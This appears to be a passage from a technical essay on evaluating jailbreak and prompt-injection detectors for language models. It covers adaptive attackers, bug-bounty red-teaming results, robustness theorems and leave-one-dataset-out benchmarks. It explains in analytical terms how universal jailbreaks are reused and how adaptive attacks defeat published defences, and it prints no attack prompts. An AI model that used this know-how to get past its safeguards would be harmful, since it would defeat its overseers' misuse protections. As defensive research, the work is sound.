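A detector that misses more attacks can still take more effort to exploit. Suppose detector D catches 93% of known attacks and detector E catches 87%. D's misses all come from one method, which gets past it on any request. E misses 13% of attacks by every method, in no particular pattern, so getting past it once doesn't help with the next request. An attacker needs answers to ten related questions and tries known attacks at random until one works.

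| | D (93% recall) | E (87% recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempts for the first answer | 14 | 8 |
| Average attempts for all ten answers | 23 | 77 |
| Chance of all ten if the service closes the account at the 30th flag | 89% | 2% |

D is harder to get past the first time, but an attacker who succeeds once can reuse the method for the other nine questions. So D is the better detector if a single answer is enough to cause harm, and E is better if the attacker needs all ten. D ranks first on the held-out test in both cases.

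Sharma and colleagues focus on the second case. They argue that someone without expertise would need help with many steps to make a chemical or biological weapon, so they worry most about "universal" jailbreaks, single strategies that work on the vast majority of questions in a field.

Responsive attackers also distort the collections of attacks that developers use for later tests. Suppose a developer deploys A and saves the attacks that get past it. A's recall on this collection is zero by definition. In the original example, the collection would contain 70 attacks, of which B catches 20, or 29%. If the developer had deployed B instead, the collection would contain the 130 attacks that B missed, and A would catch 80 of them, or 62%. Either way, the deployed detector scores lower than its proposed replacement. Real collections usually include failed attempts as well, which weakens the bias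 against the deployed detector but doesn't remove it.

### Two theorems about small changes

The robustness theorems that seem to show that every detector must fail, or that detecting attacks is inherently hard, rest on assumptions that suit images better than prompts.

Dohmatob (2019), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, considers an attacker who starts with a naturally occurring example and may move it a limited distance. The theorem assumes that the examples of each class are concentrated in a precise sense, which holds for a bell curve in many dimensions, for instance. Let σ measure the spread of the class and e be the classifier's ordinary error rate on it. The critical distance is then

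critical distance = σ √( 2 ln(1/e) )

Beyond this distance, an upper bound on the classifier's accuracy against the strongest possible attack falls rapidly. At twice the critical distance, the bound equals e, so a classifier with a 7% error rate on ordinary examples has at most 7% accuracy under such an attack.

A lower error rate increases the critical distance only slightly, from 2.0σ at 13% error to 2.3σ at 7% and 3.7σ at 0.1%. If the attacker can change every feature a little, the change needed in each is smaller by a factor of the square root of the number of features. With 10,000 features and an error of 7%, it is 0.023σ. But the theorem doesn't support a reversal, because the more accurate classifier always has the slightly larger critical distance. These distances are also only upper bounds on robustness, so they can't rank two classifiers.

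Dohmatob's experiment on real data used images of handwritten digits. A network's accuracy fell from 98% on held-out images to chance as he let the attacker change each pixel by larger amounts. He took this as a sign that the theorem may apply more widely than he could prove, but also suggested that the usual models of attack may give the attacker too much freedom.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) uses "detector" in a different sense, to mean a classifier that assigns images to classes such as "cat" or "truck" but can also reject an image that seems to have been tampered with. Tramèr proves that a detector that withstands changes up to a distance ε can be turned into an ordinary classifier, which cannot reject images, that withstands changes up to ε/2.

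Suppose an attacker has moved an image by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the altered image, the detector's label is right, and the new classifier uses that label. If the detector rejects the altered image, the new classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one the detector accepts. The search must succeed, because the original image is within range. The image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector's label for that image is also right. The search would take far too long in practice, but Tramèr argues that nobody knows how to use extra computing time to make classifiers this robust.

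He used the theorem to check the claims made for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than the best then known. One detector's results implied 75% accuracy at a distance where the best classifier reached 30%. He thought the main reason was that most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks and then concluded that the detector could withstand any attack. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found much the same with defences for language models. Most of these defences had strong results in the original papers but failed against attackers who adapted to them.

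Both theorems depend on a measure of distance between inputs. Tramèr's proof needs one that satisfies the triangle inequality, and he notes that the usual measure for a patch stuck onto an image doesn't. A suitable distance is hard to find for prompts, because adding the word "not" can make a harmful request harmless, while an attacker can rewrite every sentence of a request and still ask for the same thing. Dohmatob assumes that attackers start from a naturally occurring input, which they don't need to do with prompts, and nobody has shown that misuse requests are concentrated in the way his theorem requires. Tramèr's argument also relies on an untampered original with its own correct label, but a plain request for a chemical weapon is an attack with no innocent original. So neither theorem establishes that a prompt classifier must fail, though Tramèr's objection to fixed attacks applies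 equally to prompts.

### Fixed tests and expert attackers

Anthropic has tested its classifiers both on fixed collections of jailbreak attempts and against people paid to defeat them. Sharma and colleagues used a fixed test of 5,681 jailbreak attempts built with techniques they had kept out of training. The model refused over 95% of them with classifiers and 14% without.

For the other kind of test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer ten forbidden questions. The participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, by the researchers' estimate, and submitted 113 reports. No reported jailbreak got the prototype to answer all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service,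 which made it impractical to deploy.

The researchers then compared the prototype with an improved system that refused about 1.7% of ordinary traffic. On a sample of the participants' prompts, the improved system let through fewer attacks. But Sharma and colleagues warn that this result may not be fully representative, because the participants wrote those prompts to attack the prototype. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog about classifiers that use less compute gives a similar warning. Its test prompts came from people attacking other classifiers, so it recommends testing the new ones against attackers who adapt to them before taking the scores at face value.

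Cunningham and colleagues later had attackers test a system of the same general design as the improved one. The attackers found four jailbreaks that got it to answer all the target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Nobody had managed that against the prototype. This may reverse the order on the fixed sample, but the comparison is imperfect because the later system wasn't identical to the improved one, the target questions were different, and the prototype's very high refusal rate must have made it harder to defeat.

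Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems in this way. They counted a failure as high-risk if a jailbreak got the system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model gave.

| System | High-risk failures | Attackers' queries | Failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
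| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Production system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

The production system had the lowest failure rate. This agrees with the fixed test, where averaging a probe and a classifier also did best. But the counts are small. If the production system had been as vulnerable per query as the separate classifiers, it would still have had at most one failure about 15% of the time. The same calculation for the exchange classifier gives about 25%. The systems also protected different models, although the researchers doubt that this matters much.

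The order also depends on the measure. The exchange classifier and the cascade had almost the same failure rate per query, but attackers needed less time on average to find a high-risk failure in the cascade. However, one participant found a jailbreak that got past the exchange classifier on all eight questions, after 100 hours of work, and no participant found one for the cascade. Experts outside the bounty programme later found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with considerable effort and automated tools. So the absence of a universal jailbreak within the programme doesn't show that the cascade was harder to defeat than the exchange classifier.

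## Under what conditions does a held-out lead carry over to new attacks?

A held-out lead carries over if new attacks are mostly like the known ones, or if the leading detector doesn't fall far behind the other on the ones that differ. The held-out test contains no new attacks, so it can't show whether either condition holds, and a developer has to assume something about what attackers will do. How strong that assumption must be depends on the size of the lead and how much the two detectors' mistakes overlap.

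### Are all labellings equally likely?

The no-free-lunch theorems give every possible labelling equal weight. Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, objected to this a year after Schaffer published his conservation law. They accept that the law is true. But they argue that adding up performance over all labellings, however improbable some of them are, is relevant only in a "uniformly random universe". They propose weighting each labelling f by the probability that it occurs:

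expected performance = Σ P(f) × (accuracy under f − 1/2)

A small change in the probabilities of the possible labellings breaks the tie. In the earlier example, detectors A, B and C labelled three unseen inputs 110, 100 and 101. If the true labelling is 110 with probability 30%, and each of the other seven labellings has probability 10%, the detectors' expected accuracies are 60%, 53% and 47%. A tie is guaranteed only if every unseen input is equally likely to be an attack or benign, whatever the training labels were. Rao and colleagues see no reason to assume in advance that the world has symmetries of this kind.

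That leaves open which labellings are probable. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems mostly have simple labellings. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs the labelling. At most about one in a million possible labellings can be produced by a program at least 21 bits shorter than the labelling itself, so the uniform average consists almost entirely of patternless labellings that nobody could learn.

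To show that real labels are different, Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of several data tables and two standard image collections. The compressed version consists of the network, encoded in as few bits as possible, and the corrections needed to recover the true labels. For most of the tables, the total was much shorter than the uncompressed list of labels.

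Learning methods seem to have this same bias towards simplicity. A small network designed for images generalized well on tables of data, such as airline delays, after researchers turned each column into a pixel. GPT-3 assigned exponentially lower probability to number sequences as the formulas needed to produce them got longer. Even untrained language models with random weights were biased towards simple, repetitive sequences.

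This is good evidence that the uniform average describes an unusual world, and it helps explain why detectors work at all. It is much weaker evidence about rankings, since two detectors are usually both neural networks and presumably share the same bias towards simple rules. That bias can also favour the wrong rule. If every jailbreak in the training data ends in a strange string of characters, "flag strange endings" may be simpler than "flag requests for help with weapons". Both rules fit the data equally well, but the first fails as soon as attackers drop the strings.

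Goldblum and colleagues distinguish between problems that a method learns badly and unfamiliar or adversarial test inputs on which a trained model fails. Their argument concerns how well methods learn problems. They calculate, for example, that if a developer chose among 100 million models using 20,000 validation items, the winner's true error would exceed its validation error by less than 3.4 percentage points, with over 99% probability. (The bound they state actually gives 2.4 points.) But this calculation assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the validation items.

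Wolpert replies to all such criticism that it isn't enough to deny uniformity, and that the critic must also say which other distribution holds. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden of proof is on Wolpert. In their view, he has given no reason to put a uniform distribution on labellings, or any distribution at all, and averaging over all priors only raises the same question about the distribution over priors. They seem right that there is no special reason to think the uniform average describes the world. But a developer who rejects it still needs a reason to expect next year's attacks to favour the same detector as this year's. The labelled data can't provide that reason, because they are equally compatible with next year's attacks favouring a different detector.

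### What choosing by held-out score assumes

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's own defence of cross-validation is relative to a set of candidates that the user has chosen. Suppose a developer trains m candidate methods on half of n labelled examples and keeps the one with the fewest errors on the other half. Then

expected error of the chosen detector ≤ lowest expected error of any candidate + √( ln m / n )

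With 10 candidates and 2,000 examples, the last term is 3.4 points. With 1,000 candidates it is still only 5.9 points. If all the candidates are poor, the developer gets one that is nearly the best of them. The guarantee doesn't depend on the world being simple or on any prior over labellings.

It does require every example, including future ones, to be drawn independently from the same distribution. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that this can be relaxed to stationarity, meaning that the statistical pattern stays the same over time, "but not much beyond". Attackers who change their methods violate stationarity too. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also accept that choosing the detector with the fewest observed errors assumes that the evidence so far is not misleading. Independent sampling makes that assumption provably good for inputs from the known sources, but it remains in doubt for new attacks.

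Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that although every inductive inference needs some assumption, it doesn't follow that there is one assumption behind them all. A developer therefore only has to show that some specific claim about attackers is plausible, not that nature is regular. That claim will rest on earlier experience, which needs its own justification, and they admit that their account doesn't end this regress.

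In his doctoral dissertation, *Error Estimation and Model Selection*, Scheffer (1999) argued that believing cross-validation improves learning is equivalent to making an assumption about which problems the learner will meet. When that assumption fails, choosing by cross-validation leads to a higher final error, on average, than not choosing at all.

In Scheffer's case study, whether using held-out examples helped depended on which problems the learner faced. The learner had to recover a random rule that turns several yes-or-no attributes into a yes-or-no answer. It could either fit a rule that uses all the attributes or use held-out examples to decide how many the rule should have. When the true rule depended on every attribute, using held-out examples gave a higher error however Scheffer divided the data between training and testing. When only five of seven, eight or nine attributes mattered,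 the extra attributes greatly increased the error of the learner that fitted all of them, but made little difference to the one that used held-out examples.

Scheffer also shows that rough knowledge of which problems occur can be enough. Suppose a learner sorts its candidate rules into groups of at most k, with a 1/2 chance that the true rule is in the first group, 1/4 that it is in the second, and so on. If the learner returns a rule from the earliest group that contains one consistent with the data, it needs only

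(1/ε) × ln(2k/δ)

examples to get an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, however many groups there are. For groups of 1,000 rules, an error of 10% and 95% confidence, that is 106 examples. The learner doesn't need to know how likely each rule is within a group.

Scheffer compared selection with no selection, but a buyer deciding between two finished detectors has to select one. His analysis also assumes that training and future inputs come from the same distribution. Only the form of his argument carries over to new attacks. A developer who ranks detectors by held-out score is making a claim about which attacks will occur, and facts about attackers can make that claim more or less likely.

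### What constrains a real attack

An attack has to convey a harmful request that the model can recover from the text, so the request is still there when the disguise is new. A detector that responds to the request therefore has some chance of recognizing it in a disguise that no training example used, and a much better chance than a detector that responds to the disguise. However, the information may be split between the prompt and the reply, as in the "food flavorings" attack.

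The attack also has to work on the target model, and Cunningham and colleagues found that evading a detector can make the model's answers much worse. This requirement rules out many of the strange inputs that a uniform average would include. But it will probably rule out fewer as models improve, because a more capable model can follow a more complicated disguise.

Effort also constrains attackers. Most people who want to misuse a model can't put in the hours that participants in Anthropic's bounty programmes do, and copying a published template and inserting a new request takes much less work. Templates make much of the traffic predictable, but only until someone publishes a better one. After a single expert finds and publishes an attack, everyone else can use it with almost no effort, so an attack family that was absent one week may be common the next.

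These constraints make new attacks unlikely to be arbitrary, but whether a detector keeps its lead on them depends on the source of the lead. Suppose detector A catches 80 held-out attacks that B misses. A's held-out score would be the same whether it caught them by recognizing harmful requests through unfamiliar wording or because its training data included more copies of a popular template. In the first case, A has a good chance of staying ahead, because new attacks must still contain harmful requests. In the second, A will lose its advantage when attackers stop using the template.

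The argument from constraints is weakest when harm depends on context and the wording is ordinary. A system administrator may ask how to list the open ports on a company's computers, and so may someone planning to break into them. An attacker can also divide a harmful project into questions that chemistry students routinely ask. Such a prompt contains everything the model needs to answer it, but whether answering is harmful depends on who is asking or what the other questions are.

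Suppose these attacks are indistinguishable from benign prompts. A detector that reads only the prompt must then flag both at the same rate, so its recall on the attacks equals its false-alarm rate. If A flags 5% of such prompts and B flags 1%, A leads by 4 points, but only because its threshold is looser. If the developer sets both thresholds to flag 1%, the lead disappears. Something similar happens under the uniform average, where any gain in recall comes with an equal increase in false alarms. A detector that can read the whole conversation or the account's history might separate the attacks from the benign prompts, but a lead measured on single prompts is weak evidence of which detector would do this better.

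### How much novelty can a lead survive?

Even if the constraints make most future attacks familiar, enough unfamiliar ones could overturn a ranking. The two conditions below address how many that would take. They follow from the lead identity and are not published results. Both use the running example of 1,000 held-out attacks, in which A alone caught 80 and B alone caught 20, giving A a 6-point lead. They assume that the held-out shares are exact and that both detectors keep their thresholds and face the same attacks.

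**A limited share of wholly new attacks.** Suppose a fraction e of future attacks is wholly new, while the rest have the same mix as the held-out test. Let L be the held-out lead and let D be the most by which A could trail B on the new attacks. Then

future lead ≥ (1 − e) × L − e × D

The right-hand side is positive as long as

e < L / (L + D)

In the worst case, B catches all the new attacks and A catches none, so D is 100 points. A then keeps its lead only if e is below 6/106, or 5.7%. If A trails by at most 30 points on the new attacks, the limit is 6/36, or 16.7%.

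| Most that A can trail by on new attacks | A stays ahead while the new share is below |
|---|---|
| 100 points | 5.7% |
| 30 points | 16.7% |
| 10 points | 37.5% |
| 6 points | 50% |

By the same formula, A's held-out lead must exceed D × e/(1 − e) for A to stay ahead when a share e of future attacks is new. If a fifth are new, the lead must exceed 25 points in the worst case, or 7.5 points if A trails by at most 30 points on them. If more than half are new, even a 100-point lead is not enough in the worst case.

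Allowing for sampling error tightens these limits. The rough 95% interval for A's true lead ran from 4 to 8 points, and at 4 points the limits in the first two rows fall to 3.8% and 11.8%. A larger test would narrow that interval but would not help a developer estimate e or D. Learning that A never trails by more than 10 points on an unfamiliar family would support the ranking more than testing on a hundred times as many held-out attacks.

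**A limited change in how common known attacks are.** Now suppose that nothing is wholly new but some attacks become commoner and others rarer. Let w be the largest factor by which the frequency of any kind of attack rises or falls, where a "kind" is narrow enough that each detector either catches all of it or misses all of it. Attacks that only A catches made up 8% of the test, so they will make up at least 8%/w of future attacks. Attacks that only B catches will make up at most 2% × w. A therefore stays ahead if

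8/w > 2w, or equivalently 80/20 > w²

The ratio is 4, so w must be below 2. If w were 2, the attacks only A catches could fall to 4% and those only B catches could rise to 4%, leaving the detectors tied.

This limit depends on the ratio between the sizes of the disagreement sets rather than on the lead. Suppose A and B had the same recalls of 93% and 87%, but no attack got past both. A alone would have caught 130 attacks and B alone 70. The lead would still be 6 points, but the limit on w would be √(130/70), or about 1.4. If A instead caught everything that B caught, plus 60 more, no change in the mix could put B ahead. The two recalls don't show this difference, so it is worth also publishing how many attacks each classifier alone caught.

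The limit of 2 is uncertain because it comes from only 100 disagreements. If A's true share of disagreements were 71%, near the bottom of a 95% interval, w would have to be below about 1.6. The popularity of a jailbreak can easily change by more than that. When a provider trains its model to resist a template, attackers have good reason to stop using that template, and its share of attacks may fall almost to zero.

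Future attacks will probably include both new families and a different mix of old ones. If a fraction e is wholly new and the frequencies of the known attacks, relative to one another, change by at most a factor of w, A stays ahead while

(1 − e) × (8/w − 2w) > e × D

For w = 1.5, the second bracket is 2.3 points instead of 6, so the new share must be below 2.3% in the worst case, or below 7.2% if A trails by at most 30 points. A lead that looked decisive under McNemar's test can therefore withstand only modest change before the ranking depends on information the test didn't provide.

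A may stay ahead even when new attacks exceed the limits, and its lead grows if those attacks favour it. The conditions only identify how much novelty a lead can withstand regardless of which classifier the new attacks favour. A developer who expects more novelty than that needs evidence about which one they will favour.

### Why general bounds are too loose

Learning theorists have studied the same problem under the name of domain adaptation, where a classifier trained on one distribution has to work on another. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, give the general form of the guarantees:

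|accuracy on old inputs − accuracy on new inputs| ≤ distance between old and new

Total variation is one distance that works. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. It is 0% if the distributions are identical and 100% if they don't overlap.

Applied to attacks alone, this bound limits the change in each detector's recall to the total variation distance between old and new attacks. A's recall could fall by that distance while B's rises by the same amount, so A's lead is safe only if it is more than twice the distance. A 6-point lead is therefore safe only if the distance is below 3%. This is stricter than the 5.7% limit on wholly new attacks because that limit assumed the new attacks displaced old ones evenly, whereas here they may displace just the attacks that only A catches.

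Few, if any, new attack families are likely to meet this requirement. If the distance is 3%, even the best possible classifier would correctly sort only 51.5% of an equal mix of old and new attacks. But a person can often recognize a new family at a glance, such as when its prompts are all in code or all written as film scripts. The distance is then close to 100%, and each detector's recall could change by almost any amount without violating the bound.

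The best-known refinement comes from Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*:

error on new inputs ≤ error on old inputs + d/2 + λ

The distance d ignores differences between old and new inputs that the classifiers can't pick up. For any two classifiers of the kind in use, such as two linear probes, the rate at which they disagree can change between old and new inputs, and d is twice the largest such change over all pairs. The term λ is the lowest sum of error on old inputs and error on new inputs that any single classifier of that kind can achieve.

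When we compare recall, λ is zero because a detector that flags everything makes no errors on old or new attacks. If we apply the bound to both detectors, taking A's worst case and B's best, A stays ahead if its lead is more than d. For the bound to guarantee this, the largest change in disagreement must be below 3 points. The change can be that small even when total variation is large, since attacks may differ in ways that no detector of that kind responds to.

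In practice, d is usually large too, because it covers all possible pairs of classifiers. Among linear probes on thousands of activations, some pair will often agree on nearly every old attack and disagree on nearly every attack in a new family, even if no one would deploy either probe. For A and B, only the change in their own two disagreement sets matters, and estimating that change requires a sample of the new attacks. A developer with that sample can measure the lead on it directly and doesn't need the bound.

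### Does better accuracy on old data predict better accuracy on new data?

Miller and colleagues thought that theory was too pessimistic. They trained more than 3,000 models, mostly on images, and ran about 100,000 tests comparing each model's accuracy on held-out data with its accuracy on data from a different source. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the points in many cases fell almost exactly on a line. Models usually did worse on the new data, but those that scored higher on the held-out data still tended to score higher on the new data.

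R² measures how well the line fits and is 1 when all points lie exactly on it. It was 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and tested on a later reproduction of that collection. It was 0.996 for 219 models tested on a reproduction of the larger ImageNet collection, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Both old methods and modern neural networks followed the pattern. Changing the amount of training data moved a model along the line.

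The researchers plotted accuracies on a transformed scale, which stretches the distances near 0% and 100%. They also described a simple setting in which the line must appear. The two classes form bell-shaped clouds in many dimensions, and the shift moves the clouds' centres in a way that includes a random direction. For linear classifiers,

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ slope × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ is the transformation. With a slope of 0.7, the value in one of their simulations, accuracies of 93% and 87% would become 85% and 78%. Both fall, and their order stays the same.

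A high R² across a large collection of models, from very bad to very good, can still leave the order of two close competitors uncertain, and developers are more likely to be choosing between two strong detectors than between a strong one and a weak one. Suppose accuracies on the new attacks have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the transformed scale and the models' departures from the line follow a bell curve. With an R² of 0.98 and a slope of 0.7, models with held-out accuracies of 93% and 87% would change places on the new attacks less than 1% of the time, but models at 93% and 92% would do so about 31% of the time. With an R² of 0.5 and the same slope, even the 6-point lead would reverse about 31% of the time.

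Miller and colleagues reported several exceptions. In the most worrying one, models had to classify whether images of tissue contained a tumour. Models with about 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from roughly 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a hospital that was absent from training. The task was the same, and the images differed mainly in how the hospitals stained and photographed the tissue. One possible cause of the spread is that many test images came from the same slides. In a separate experiment, the researchers filled a test set with near-copies of a few images, and accuracy on new data became more variable. Jailbreak collections can have the same defect, as in the attack family whose published prompts all repeated one harmful request.

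Even adding random noise to images could weaken the linear relationship between old and new accuracy. With ordinary noise on the CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images. Small details of a shift can therefore determine whether old accuracy predicts new accuracy, and the equivalent details of a future attack would be hard to know.

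In a test on wildlife photographs from new camera locations, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on the task. This matters for detectors because developers often build them from different language models with different training data. If A and B are on different lines, B can do better on new attacks even if each line fits perfectly and slopes upwards.

The theoretical setting also assumes that the shift is independent of the classifiers. Miller and colleagues note that if an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the shift, the relation between accuracy before and after it can be highly non-linear. Their results therefore give some reason to expect a ranking to hold after a change not aimed at the classifiers, such as users in a new country, but much less reason to expect it to hold against an attacker who adapts to them.

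*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) later found that the line became a moon-shaped curve in the presence of spurious correlations, features that go with the right label in the training data but have no real connection to it. The curve also undermined a method that uses how often pairs of models agree to predict accuracy on new data without labels. Models agreed on the new data more often than the accuracy pattern would suggest, so a developer who relied on agreement would overestimate accuracy. Two detectors can agree about a new prompt because both rely on the same irrelevant cue.

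*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that higher held-out accuracy can even go with lower accuracy on new data. In one experiment, models learned to recognize handwritten digits whose colour was a partial clue to the label, and some of the training labels were wrong. The negative relation appeared among models that fitted the training data completely, including the wrong labels, when the colour clue was weaker in the new data. With clean labels, or with training stopped early, the relation was positive again. Labels for misuse prompts are often debatable and attack collections are full of surface cues, so a detector's training data could easily meet both conditions, though the effects may not be strong enough to reverse a ranking.

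Research since 2025 has mostly narrowed the question. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) starts from the observation that language models with better accuracy in a familiar domain are also likely to do better in others. Scores on two unfamiliar test sets may therefore correlate just because some models are better overall. The paper removes the part of each score that familiar-domain accuracy predicts and correlates what is left. A developer could do the same with attack families. If classifier A does better on one new family than its held-out accuracy predicts, the remaining correlation indicates whether to expect the same on another.

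Held-out accuracy is a poor guide to how well a classifier can recognize that an input is unfamiliar, which is a different skill from labelling it correctly. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 image models on how well various methods could use them to spot images unlike their training data. Up to 76% accuracy, the level of a standard baseline model, detection tended to improve with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Above that level, there was almost no relationship (−0.08). A developer who plans to send unfamiliar prompts to a human reviewer should therefore test that ability separately.

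Some recent evidence also suggests that detectors' mistakes on unfamiliar data follow a pattern. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained or prompted other models to predict when a detector's verdict would be wrong, and tested the predictions on held-out datasets. Methods that put examples in a language model's prompt were 10 to 26 percentage points more accurate than trusting every verdict, and two of the three such methods helped on 11 of the 13 datasets. This could not happen if mistakes on new data were unrelated to mistakes on old data. The results were less consistent for models fine-tuned to make the predictions, and one of these did worse than trusting every verdict for two of the three detectors.

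A predictor can improve on always trusting the detector only in cases where the detector is wrong, so a 26-point improvement also means that the detectors are wrong at least 26% of the time, on average across the left-out datasets. If errors are that common on unfamiliar data, two detectors could easily swap ranks. Predicting one detector's mistakes doesn't show whether another would make fewer, so the ranking has to be measured on attacks that neither detector was trained on.

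## Do detectors keep their order when a whole dataset or attack type is left out of training?

The order often changes. Detectors with almost the same score on held-out prompts can score very differently on a dataset that none of them trained on, and in one study the weakest detector became the best. How much the order changes depends on the dataset, the measure and how closely the new attacks resemble those in training.

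### An early comparison

In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained four detectors on 18 datasets. They tested each one on held-out prompts from those datasets and on nine other datasets left out of training. Three of the detectors were small language models (BERT, DeBERTa and GPT2) fine-tuned to recognize attacks. The fourth was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees and here used only the words in the prompt.

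| Detector | Recall, held-out test | Recall, unfamiliar datasets | Accuracy, held-out test | Accuracy, unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 96.3% | 91.0% | 99.1% | 96.9% |
| BERT | 91.7% | 74.7% | 98.2% | 96.2% |
| GPT2 | 85.9% | 75.5% | 97.4% | 97.9% |
| Random forest | 61.8% | 39.6% | 93.8% | 97.9% |

The ranking by recall stayed almost the same. BERT led GPT2 by 6 points on the held-out test and trailed it by 1 on the unfamiliar datasets, but that 1-point gap was only three attacks out of 376. DeBERTa stayed first and the random forest last. DeBERTa also had the highest AUROC on both tests, so its lead in recall wasn't just due to a loose threshold.

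The random forest ranked last in accuracy on the held-out test but tied for first on the unfamiliar prompts, even though it missed 60% of the attacks there. Attacks made up only 3.5% of the unfamiliar prompts, compared with 16% of the held-out test, so missing most of them lowered its accuracy only slightly. It also flagged only about 2 of the 10,327 benign prompts.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

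The result of a test on one fixed group of unfamiliar datasets may depend heavily on which datasets the researchers chose. A leave-one-dataset-out test instead leaves out each dataset in turn, trains the classifier on the rest and tests it on the one left out. *When Benchmarks Lie*, a workshop paper by Max Fomin, applies this test to 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them attacks. The attacks include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and indirect prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material such as an email that the model processes for a user.

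Fomin merged two similar datasets, which left 17 to test. For comparison, he also ran ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets before splitting them into fifths. Almost every test prompt then has others from the same dataset in the training data. Each detector was a linear probe on the activations of one of four language models. The table gives the AUROCs, and the last number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

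| Language model | Cross-validation | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |

In cross-validation, the four probes are within 0.3 points of each other and Llama's is last. When whole datasets are left out of training, the spread grows to 9 points and Llama's probe is second. With so many prompts, even the 0.2-point gap between Llama and the Qwen models in cross-validation is too large to be sampling noise, but it reverses on unfamiliar datasets. A developer who chose Qwen-3.5-4B over Llama because of that gap would get a probe that puts 155 of every 1,000 attack-benign pairs in the wrong order on unfamiliar datasets, instead of 88.

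Gemma's probe has the highest AUROC in both columns, but this doesn't show that it is the best. On left-out datasets, the better of two probes on Gemma reached 76.2% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for Llama's.

Leaving a whole dataset out of training lowered accuracy by very different amounts depending on the dataset, which can change how detectors rank. On Llama, Fomin found that accuracy on the safeguard dataset fell from 97.9% on held-out prompts to 96.7% when the whole dataset was left out, while accuracy on jayavibhav fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. Results on the same dataset can also vary widely between models. On InjecAgent, a set of attacks planted in the output of software tools, probes had a recall of 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and 0% with Qwen-3.5-2B. Model size doesn't explain this difference, since a probe on a middle layer of the much larger Llama-3.3-70B caught only 28.7%.

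Part of the fall in AUROC comes from unfamiliar benign prompts rather than new attacks. On Llama, the probe flagged 0.8% of held-out emails from Enron, a collection of real business email, when other Enron emails were in training, and 17.4% when none were. The AUROCs also pool scores from 17 separately trained probes, whose scores may not be on the same scale. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. Pooling can't explain the whole fall, though, because some AUROCs were low even within a single left-out dataset. The lowest was 0.655, on the indirect-injection benchmark BIPIA.

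Fomin says the test doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt to the detector. All 17 datasets were fixed before he trained any probes, so nobody wrote a prompt to defeat the probes. *Gate AI (2026)*, which evaluates a detector on 16 public benchmarks, also uses leave-one-dataset-out testing as one of several checks on how well results generalize.

### No method was best on every dataset

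Fomin also compared three methods on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B: the linear probe on raw activations, a small neural network, and a linear probe on sparse features. The sparse features come from a separate network that re-expresses the activations as 131,072 numbers, nearly all of them zero for any one token. Researchers hope that each number corresponds to a single concept. With datasets left out, the raw probe had the highest pooled AUROC, 0.912, against 0.841 for the neural network and 0.838 for the sparse probe.

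The raw probe was nonetheless the outright winner on only 3 of the 17 datasets by accuracy. The sparse probe won 4, the neural network won 6, and the other 4 were ties for first place. These are five of the datasets:

| Dataset left out | Raw probe | Sparse probe | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA (instructions planted in emails, tables and code) | 63.1% | 26.1% | 60.1% |
| LLMail (instructions planted in emails) | 71.4% | 58.4% | 45.8% |
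| jayavibhav (jailbreaks and injections) | 69.1% | 76.6% | 75.6% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 79.4% | 65.2% | 84.4% |
| AdvBench (direct harmful requests) | 90.8% | 92.9% | 97.1% |

Brodley called this pattern selective superiority in 1993. The raw probe had the best overall accuracy largely because two of its three wins were on BIPIA and LLMail, which together make up almost a quarter of the prompts. A developer who expected mostly password extraction would choose a different detector.

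The order of methods also differs between models. On Gemma, the sparse probe beat the raw one, with 76.2% accuracy against 68.3%. Results also depend on which token's activations the probe uses. On Llama, switching from the end of the user's message to the end of the prompt cut recall on LLMail from 71% to 29%, but raised recall on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 43% to 65%.

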